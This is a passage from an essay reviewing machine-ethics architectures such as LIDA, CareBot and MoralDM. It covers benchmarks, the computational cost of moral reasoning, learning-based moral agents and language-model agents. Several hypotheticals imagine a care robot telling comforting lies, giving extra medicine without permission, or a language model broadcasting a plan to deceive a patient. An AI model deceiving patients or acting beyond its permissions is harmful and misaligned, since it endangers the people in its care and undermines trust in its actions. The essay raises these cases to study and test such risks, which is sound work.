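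Without a shared test, researchers have trouble showing that they have improved an architecture. Blass and Forbus could run their new version of MoralDM and the original on the same eight dilemmas and see that the new one did better. The dilemmas covered very little of morality, but they gave the team a reason to prefer one version. Nobody had a comparable way to tell whether a new version of CareBot provided better care.

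A benchmark needs correct answers, and moral disagreement makes these hard to choose. Tolmeijer and colleagues considered three possible sources for them:

- Public opinion can be wrong even when most people agree, as it once was about slavery in much of the world.
- Experts in ethics disagree about basic questions, and some critics doubt that they have special expertise at all.
- The law has little to say about everyday conduct. Most lies are legal, but few people would want a robot carer that lied to them constantly.

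Tolmeijer and colleagues also thought that moral disagreement was easy to exaggerate. Extreme dilemmas are rare, and in many kinds of work experts and the public broadly agree about how to behave. Nearly everyone would expect a robot carer to call for help when a patient falls. Disagreement therefore helps explain why the field has no universal moral test, but it is a poor reason to have no test of a carer's ordinary duties. They recommended collecting typical cases for each kind of work, with answers that experts in that work agree on.

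They also suggested that the field might consist of separate groups that confirm their own assumptions and rarely communicate. One group worked on norms for communities of agents, another on translating ethical theories into logic, and a third on machine learning. If so, the groups would have had difficulty establishing a common benchmark even where they agreed about the answers.

The lack of benchmarks is documented, and we can infer fairly confidently that it slowed research, because Tolmeijer and colleagues and Hajdas both found it difficult to compare systems. But the lack of benchmarks affected all of machine ethics, including the top-down programs that researchers kept publishing at a good pace, so it doesn't explain why hybrids in particular became rarer.

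### The cost of simulating consequences

A machine that tries to choose the best action by simulating every possible future soon has far too many to consider. Suppose a robot carer can take *a* different actions at each step, and each of *p* people can react to an action in *r* ways. If the robot looks *k* steps ahead, the number of possible futures is:

(*a* × *r*ᵖ)ᵏ

With five actions and three patients who can each cooperate or object, one step has 5 × 2³ = 40 possible outcomes. Four steps have 40⁴, or 2,560,000 possible outcomes. This is still manageable for a computer that can simulate a million futures a second.

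With ten patients, however, each step has 5,120 possible outcomes, and four steps have about 690 trillion. The same computer would need nearly 22 years to simulate them all. Each additional patient doubles the number of outcomes at every step, which multiplies the four-step total by 16. If the patients' reactions were certain, the robot would only have to estimate one more person's feelings in each future for each additional patient.

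Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, showed that a similar explosion occurs even if a machine never has to predict anything. He imagined an agent with an oracle, a device that returns the correct moral value of any plan in one operation. To choose a single action from *n* possibilities, the agent needs only *n* questions. The number of questions explodes when the agent can combine actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. Two medicines, for example, may each help a patient but be dangerous together.

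The agent therefore has to ask about every combination of actions, and *n* distinct actions have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If order also matters, as it does when a robot must check a patient's allergies before giving a medicine, the number of plans grows roughly as fast as *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). Four actions give 15 unordered plans or 64 ordered ones, and ten give 1,023 or 9,864,100.

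Real agents have no oracle, and Stenseke found that predicting consequences adds further difficulties. Calculating the exact probability of an event in a network of uncertain causes is hard in general, and approximating it well can be just as hard. Computer scientists know of no method for such problems that stays reasonably fast on every case as the problem grows, and most believe none exists. For some decisions made with incomplete information and no fixed time limit, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

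Rules do not necessarily avoid the problem. A robot can quickly check whether an action is on a forbidden list, but a rule such as "treat others as they would wish" requires it to work out what they wish. If those people are also trying to predict the robot, the calculation becomes harder. Stenseke concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best results possible with limited resources.

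Stenseke acknowledged that exponential growth matters little if the problem stays small, since a computer can easily compare 15 plans. A designer can often keep it small. If the carer looks two steps ahead and, at each step, considers only two promising actions and simulates two reactions from the one patient in the room, it has to examine only (2 × 2)² = 16 futures. It can also use rules to discard bad actions before simulating anything, or fall back on a default action when time runs out.

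LIDA deliberates on one proposal at a time, and Madl and Franklin wanted limits on any simulation. Its designers never intended it to search through every possible future. People must also take such shortcuts, so needing them does not count against machines in particular.

A shortcut may leave out something important. The carer that simulates only the patient in the room could ignore someone next door who needs help more. Stenseke pointed out that an approximate method might find a plan worth 50 when the best plan is worth 100, and its designer would have to justify accepting the difference. He also warned of "optimistic conservatism", the hope that a quick rule will go on working because it has worked before. An agent that follows such a rule may never discover a better choice. To avoid this, it needs to recognise when to stop and think. LIDA's designers hoped to make this possible by having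 unfamiliar situations hold the agent's attention.

The amount of computation required clearly influenced the design of moral machines, and Hajdas lists it among Madl and Franklin's reasons for choosing simple constraints. It explains the slowdown much less well, because LIDA was not yet developed enough for faster computers to help. CareBot, for example, could not compare even two simulated outcomes of the decision about the diabetic patient's dessert.

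### Small teams, money and Franklin's death

The LIDA group was small for what it was trying to build. Only two or three people wrote each of the main papers on LIDA's moral design, and the wider group had several other projects under way. Work on moral deliberation probably had to compete with those projects, and a larger team might have finished it.

Franklin died in 2023, eight years after the CareBot chapter, so his death can't explain why the moral work slowed. It may have made a revival less likely, since he had led the development of both IDA and LIDA. But Kugele completed his additions to LIDA that same year, so at least one younger researcher could still extend the architecture.

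A shortage of money may also have contributed. IDA was built for the Navy to do a definite task, whereas CareBot was a demonstration in a simulated care home. Without the grant records, however, any claim that work on moral decision-making in LIDA stopped for lack of funds is a guess.

### The move to machine learning

The survey only partly supports the view that deep learning caused the slowdown. Five of the seven bottom-up entries date from 2016 to 2018, compared with one of the twelve hybrids. This fits the remark by Tolmeijer and colleagues that bottom-up methods became more popular as neural networks succeeded elsewhere. But in those years, the first after CareBot, people who built moral machines were still more likely to write rules than to train a network. Of the 20 entries from that period, 14 were top-down, and only about 10% of all the papers in the survey relied purely on learning.

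The survey may underestimate the change, because it excluded work on human moral data that gave no implementation details. It also ends too early to include the language-model agents that later combined fast and deliberate moral decisions. Machine learning therefore plausibly explains why few researchers returned to LIDA in the 2020s, but it is a weaker explanation for the slowdown that began around 2015. Counts of papers can't show whether individual researchers left cognitive architectures for machine learning.

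Learning can spare designers from writing a robot's knowledge by hand, but it does not remove the problem of moral content. Stenseke argued that moral learning works only if designers already have a fairly clear idea of what counts as good performance, and that they then need to justify this idea. For example, a care robot rewarded for keeping patients calm would learn something different from one rewarded for telling them the truth.

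Learned systems are also harder to inspect. The researchers whose work Hajdas reviewed valued cognitive architectures partly because people can follow how these systems reach a decision, and were generally optimistic about continuing. Their optimism is weak evidence that the approach will succeed, since people who had given up on architectures would be unlikely to publish new ones. But it suggests that the remaining researchers saw a reason to accept the extra work.

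### Doubts about whether moral machines are wanted

Some critics questioned the aim of letting machines make moral decisions. In 2014 Patrick Hew argued that artificial moral agents were infeasible with foreseeable technology. In 2017 Amitai and Oren Etzioni argued that people should treat smart machines as partners rather than expect them to function on their own. Others held that a machine should not act autonomously where people disagree about the right action.

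In response to the last of these views, Tolmeijer and colleagues argued that doing nothing is also a moral choice. A robot that waits for people to agree about a patient's treatment leaves the patient untreated in the meantime. They added that banning autonomous machines would mean giving up their benefits, such as the reduction in traffic accidents that self-driving cars might bring. But they took the case for partnership seriously and called for more research on programs that help people make ethical decisions. Such a program might summarise the facts, list the possible actions or recommend one of them. About 15% of the papers in their survey already described systems that judged a situation and left the action to a person.

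These documented doubts are unlikely to have caused much of the slowdown. Researchers published more moral machines per year in the three years after 2015 than before, so the critics had not put them off the subject. Stenseke also thought arguments about whether machines could have free will or consciousness had been of little practical use to designers.

The proposal for decision support could still have reduced interest in architectures like LIDA. If a program only advises a nurse about a patient who refuses his medicine, the nurse can notice that he is frightened, respond to him and decide when the matter needs more thought. The program then needs good rules and accurate facts but has much less use for quick reactions of its own.

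## Fast and deliberate moral decisions in learning agents and language models, 2022–2026

LIDA's designers used activation to determine how much a rule should count in a decision, but nobody built the process that was supposed to supervise this. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder proposed in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* that an agent could learn this weighting from results. Like other reinforcement learners, their program comes to favour whatever has earned the most reward, and so learns how far to rely on moral rules and how far on cost-benefit reasoning.

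### Learning which strategy to trust

As in Greene's account, rules belong to the fast side of this design and cost-benefit reasoning to the slow side. A "meta-control" system above them picks a strategy for each decision. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, described two versions of the learning. In the first, each strategy has a value, *Q*, which changes after every decision that uses the strategy:

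new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (evaluation − old *Q*)

The evaluation measures how morally right the decision seems once its results are known, and α sets the speed of learning. The agent is more likely to use a strategy with a higher *Q* for its next decision. In an invented example, cost-benefit reasoning starts with a *Q* of 0.5, and α is 0.2. A robot carer uses it to justify a white lie, the patient cheers up, and the evaluation is 0.9, so *Q* rises to 0.58. If a second lie goes badly and the evaluation is 0.1, *Q* falls to about 0.48.

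In the second version, the program estimates how often each strategy leads to a good outcome. If it starts with assumed counts of one success and one failure, then records three more successes and one more failure, its estimate is 4/6, or about 67%.

The researchers tested these ideas on people, who worked through 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. After each choice, participants read about the outcome. In one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, and the reverse was true in the other. The rule sometimes called for acting and sometimes for doing nothing, so nobody could succeed by always answering "yes".

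In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last when that option led to good results. When following rules led to good results, the share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%.

People could have produced this pattern by learning something simpler, such as that acting leads to better outcomes. Maier and colleagues therefore compared models that learn about strategies with models that learn only about acting or not acting, and with models that don't learn. The table gives the share of participants whose choices the strategy-learning models explained best in the three later experiments.

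| Experiment | Cost-benefit reasoning succeeded | Rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.4% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 41.9% |

When rules succeeded, models that learned about acting or not acting fitted most participants better. Maier and colleagues suggested that this was because cost-benefit reasoning is one strategy, while there are many moral rules. Someone who had learned that telling the truth works out well could not apply that lesson to a dilemma about killing. The same problem would affect a machine that gave all its rules a single shared value. If a robot carer's rule against white lies turned out well or badly, the robot would also rely more or less on its rule against giving medicine without permission.

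Learning about strategies also affected later decisions. Participants in the second experiment divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional research. Participants whose cost-benefit reasoning had succeeded gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. This difference was barely significant, and the third experiment, with twice as many people, found no significant effect on donations across all participants. The effect was much clearer in people whose choices gave strong evidence of strategy learning. In the fourth experiment, it appeared even in a seemingly unrelated study about two hours later.

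For a machine, such general learning could be dangerous as well as useful. If the robot carer told several comforting lies and the patients all seemed happier, its trust in cost-benefit reasoning would increase. It might then be more willing to give an extra dose of medicine without permission, even though the lies provided no evidence that it can judge doses.

Maier and colleagues thought their architecture could make AI decisions safer. So far, only its learning component has been run, as a model of people's choices. The model did not need separate reasoners for the two strategies, because the experimenters had written each story so that one option followed a rule and the other was expected to produce better results. The participants also judged the outcomes themselves. A robot would have to find the relevant rule and predict the results of each option, and somebody would have to supply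 evaluations of those results.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a bad result

An agent can use the right strategy and still get a bad result. For example, a robot may tell a patient the truth just after his daughter has cancelled her visit, and he may be upset about the visit. The first version of the learning rule would still reduce the robot's trust in honesty. An agent with a model of what causes results could recognise that honesty did not upset him.

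Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, tested whether people's moral learning is model-based or model-free. The 130 participants each completed 125 trials in which they directed a runaway wagon carrying explosives and pathogens. On the left track, it might contaminate a city's water and infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of its victims. On the right track, which the authorities had closed, it might kill a colleague. Moral rules favoured the left track, while cost-benefit reasoning favoured the right. In 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon down the track the participant had not chosen.

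When the computer worked, participants repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it made an error, they did so 88.6% and 88.7% of the time, respectively. A participant who simply repeated whatever had preceded a good outcome would have ignored the error. One who used a model of the system would have become less likely to repeat a choice that had succeeded only because of an error. The results fall between these patterns, and the researchers concluded that people learn in both ways.

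The effects were small because participants nearly always repeated their last choice. The rule option was also on the left in every trial, so participants may have been learning about a track rather than a moral strategy. The 13 dilemmas were better for distinguishing between these two kinds of learning.

### Deliberation between a goal and its constraints

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) describes a working agent that deliberated before every move instead of learning which strategy to trust. The agent had to reach a goal on a grid by a short route. Certain squares and moves carried penalties, which represented ethical and safety rules. The agent had two policies, each of which gave the probability of choosing each possible action in a given situation. Only one policy took the penalties into account.

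To combine them, the researchers used a psychological theory of choice called multi-alternative decision field theory. The agent's attention switches at random between the two policies, and each time it compares the options using only the policy it is attending to. It then updates its preferences:

*P*(*t* + 1) = *S* × *P*(*t*) + *V*(*t* + 1)

*P* holds the preferences so far, and *V* holds the latest comparison. *S* determines how much of the existing preferences is kept and how strongly similar options inhibit each other. The agent acts when one preference reaches a threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

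In an invented example, a robot carer can take a shortcut across a wet floor or go around. The goal policy gives the shortcut a probability of 0.8 and the detour 0.2, so the shortcut has an advantage of 0.6. The constraint policy gives the shortcut 0.1 and the detour 0.9, so the shortcut has a disadvantage of 0.8. The example assumes that 90% of each preference carries over to the next step and that the options do not inhibit each other. If the robot attends to the goal for two steps and then to the constraints for two, its preference for the shortcut after each step is 0.6, 1.14, 0.23 and −0.60. It takes the shortcut if it stops after three steps and the detour if it stops after four.

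Loreggia and colleagues proved that this method can reproduce patterns of choice that a weighted average of the policies cannot, such as people's tendency to prefer a compromise to options that each excel in only one respect. In their experiments, the agent made better decisions than one using the weighted average, and its routes were closer to those people had chosen in an online study.

Both the learned policies and the deliberation ran, so they were tested more fully than LIDA's proposers and objectors ever were. But the deliberation compares probabilities and does not use reasons, so the robot could not consider that the floor has dried since someone put up the warning sign. The agent also imitates people's willingness to break rules. This is useful for the systems the researchers hope to build, which would predict when someone is about to act unethically and warn that person, but people's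 willingness to cross a wet floor is a poor reason to let a robot do it.

### A learner that acts on reasons

In a 2025 master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz gives reasons an explicit place in a learning agent. This was unusual, since Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, describe a recent trend of building such agents without drawing on moral philosophy. Dargasz used John Horty's logic of reasons and an earlier design by Kevin Baum and others.

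In the thesis's main example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Other people use the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the river if it bumps into them. People sometimes fall in by themselves, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot's learned delivery skill is its fast part. The deliberate part is a reasoning unit with default rules, which link a fact to a duty unless something overrides it:

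- δ₁: someone is on the bridge → do not push anyone off
- δ₂: someone is in the water → rescue them

The unit first finds the relevant rules, which are those whose factual conditions hold. It then checks whether any two of them impose conflicting duties, meaning that no available action complies with both. If one ranks higher, it defeats the other. The robot can act on any set of relevant, undefeated rules that are compatible with one another, as long as no other such rule could be added.

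Suppose someone is in the water, and the robot's next step towards them would knock another person off the bridge. If the robot has not yet learned how to rank δ₁ and δ₂, it can act on either one alone, and it picks at random because standing still would also be a choice.

Its duties then affect its behaviour in one of two ways. A constraint such as δ₁ removes the dangerous actions, and the delivery skill chooses the best of those that remain. A moral goal such as δ₂ transfers control from the delivery skill to a separate rescue skill, which then chooses each action. This solves the problem of the robot that finishes its owner's errand while a stranger needs help, which a check on finished plans could not solve.

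The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, who can be a person, a group or another program. If the robot acts wrongly, the judge names the duty it violated and the fact that created the duty. The robot adds a rule linking that fact to that duty if it doesn't already have one, and ranks the rule above all those it has just acted on. For example, if the robot followed δ₁ and left someone in the water, the judge could name the duty to rescue and the fact that someone was drowning. The robot would then rank the rescue rule, δ₂, above δ₁ whenever they conflict.

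### What ran in the bridge world

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in small grid worlds with two shores and up to three bridges. Neural networks learned to deliver the package, rescue people and predict which action might push someone off a bridge. The judge was a program whose fixed rules put rescue first. In initial tests, the robot learned both reasons and their order of priority from the judge's feedback, and behaved in line with the duties it inferred. Dargasz also thought the robot compared favourably with a popular method that builds ethics into the rewards.

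Both parts therefore affected what the robot did. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that it can discover moral reasons. This is because the robot received a direct signal from the simulation when someone was in the water, and the judge already had the rules the robot was supposed to learn.

The learned order is also too simple for some cases. Dargasz wrote that a robot that puts rescue first is arguably justified in pushing someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. But the person it pushes may also drown, and the order ignores how many people are in danger and how likely the rescue is to succeed. Dargasz acknowledged that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggested using expected outcomes to set priorities in future.

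The definition of conflict adds to this problem because only the action the robot's rescue skill would choose in a given situation counts as complying with the duty to rescue. If the quickest route would push someone off a bridge, the two duties conflict, even if the robot could use a second bridge to save the drowning person a moment later without endangering anyone.

Disagreement between judges would cause a different problem. Suppose a second judge tells the robot that it should have ranked δ₁ first. Under the published procedure, the robot adds this ranking without removing the old one, so each rule ranks above the other. By the definitions in the thesis, each then defeats the other, and the robot recognises neither duty. A care home that let both doctors and relatives correct its robot would first need a way to settle their disagreements.

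The feedback also cannot improve a skill. If the robot's rules correctly call for a rescue but the robot carries it out badly, the judge's criticism has no effect, because the rules don't need correcting. The rescue network learns from separate rewards, which someone also has to design.

### A slow system as teacher

In Dargasz's robot, the reasoning unit is present whenever the robot acts. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposed using a slow system to train a fast one. The slow system would construct arguments from several ethical perspectives, discard the unacceptable ones and weigh the rest, in ordinary language that people could follow. No argument could fall below a universal moral threshold. Within that limit, the system would learn to weigh the remaining considerations in context, including those of a particular culture or institution. Faster models trained on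 its conclusions would act when there was no time for the slow system to reason.

Yaacov described the framework as conceptual and the training of the fast models as "envisioned". Neither the fast nor the deliberate models have been run, so the proposal provides no evidence of how well a fast model would learn from a deliberate one.

In one of the paper's examples, Mr. Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment, resists essential treatment and endangers himself and people nearby. Concern for the consequences favours sedating him at once, while respect for his autonomy and dignity counts against it. Yaacov's robot compromises with minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance. But Mr. Johnson is already struggling, so in practice the fast model would probably have to produce this answer.

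If the fast model had learned only the slow model's conclusions, it might have picked up the habit of lightly sedating confused patients who resist. It would then do the same to a confused patient who resists because the nurse has brought the wrong medicine. To find out whether the training works, researchers would need to compare the two models on cases unlike those the fast one learned from, and test whether the fast model recognises when to hand a case back to the slow one.

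Yaacov mentions critics who found Wallach and colleagues' design morally ambiguous because it has no explicit ethical theory. That description is fair, since the designers themselves called the architecture morally neutral. The pluralist framework rules out more, but it would still have to learn how much weight to give each consideration it permits, so its choices would also depend heavily on its training.

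Two existing systems come closer to working examples. As Yaacov describes it, a 2024 system by Dognin and colleagues generates short statements of what different ethical perspectives recommend, then merges them using weights learned from similar situations. Yaacov objects that deliberation can reveal facts that change the situation, so the learned weights may no longer apply. The objection is persuasive in Mr. Johnson's case, since finding out about the wrong medicine should change the whole decision.

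Dubey and colleagues (2025) start with an agent trained to complete a task. Their system scores the agent's possible actions from five moral perspectives, briefly explains each score, and chooses the action that best combines success with moral approval. Yaacov objects that this affects only how the agent pursues its task, never whether it should. For example, a robot carer told to make a patient take his medicine might find the kindest way to pressure him but never consider leaving him alone.

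### What language models change

A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that controls it. The harness writes the model's instructions, processes its answers, keeps track of the agent's state and calls tools such as web browsers. It runs a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete.

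This loop resembles LIDA's cognitive cycle, and a designer could add a moral process to it. The model might quickly propose an action, then receive the relevant rules and look for objections before the harness carried it out. However, if the same model both proposed and reviewed the action, it could easily miss the same fact twice. A written objection would help only if it could change or stop the action.

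As of October 2026, no published agent appears to combine LIDA with a language model. There also appears to be no published agent built as a cognitive architecture around a language model in which separate fast and deliberate moral parts have both been run and tested. The components exist, but nobody has measured what combining them would add.

Language models remove much of the earlier difficulty of interpreting ordinary English. IDA and MoralDM could handle only predictable or simplified English, but a modern model can interpret a patient's own explanation of why he refuses his medicine. It could also help with the feedback in Dargasz's design by turning a nurse's complaint into a duty and a reason. But if it misinterpreted the complaint, the robot might learn a bad rule and rank it above a good one.

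Perception has become easier too. Van Duijn and colleagues include models that process images as well as text, so a robot, unlike CareBot, would not need ready-made labels for its surroundings. But it still has to get the important facts right. A robot that mistakes a sleeping patient for an unconscious one may reason well and still call an ambulance unnecessarily.

With language models, designers also have to write much less knowledge by hand. CareBot's designers would have had to program what sugar does to people with diabetes, while a language model can draw on what it has learned from medical texts. This general knowledge doesn't include how much insulin a particular patient took this morning, and it doesn't settle how much his wish for dessert should count against his health.

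An agent must also decide how much to think about. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) divide the computation required for moral reasoning into breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of people or other morally relevant things the agent represents, plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth is the number of steps it looks ahead. The computation needed to follow one plan grows roughly in proportion to breadth × depth, and the agent may have many plans to compare.

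For example, a nurse's instructions may affect two patients who don't affect each other. Three people and two influences give a breadth of 5. If the robot treats the patients as one group, it represents only the nurse, the group and one influence, for a breadth of 3. With 15 units of effort, it can look three steps ahead if it represents the patients separately, or five if it groups them. But under Kanwal and colleagues' definitions, grouping the patients means it must treat them identically, which would be a bad plan if only one of them has diabetes.

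They make the trade-off explicit and argue that designers should focus on how agents expand and allocate their capacity for moral reasoning, rather than on copying human judgments. Their theory assumes that the agent can already measure moral value. A language model can make the reasoning easier to program, but a robot still needs a way to detect that the two patients differ before it groups them together.

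### A workspace inside a language model

LIDA's designers deliberately built in a global workspace. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like representations in a trained language model, which suggests that some of the organisation LIDA's designers wanted may develop through training.

It does not show that the model controls its actions morally. A workspace can broadcast a plan to deceive a patient as widely as it broadcasts the patient's refusal of treatment. Even if the refusal is in the workspace, other information may determine what the agent does.

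Researchers could test this in a language-model agent that is about to give someone medicine. They could check whether the person's refusal appears in these representations, then remove or strengthen it there and see whether the agent's action changes. They would also need to test cases where the refusal is mentioned only once, early in a long conversation, and the agent has strong instructions to finish its task.
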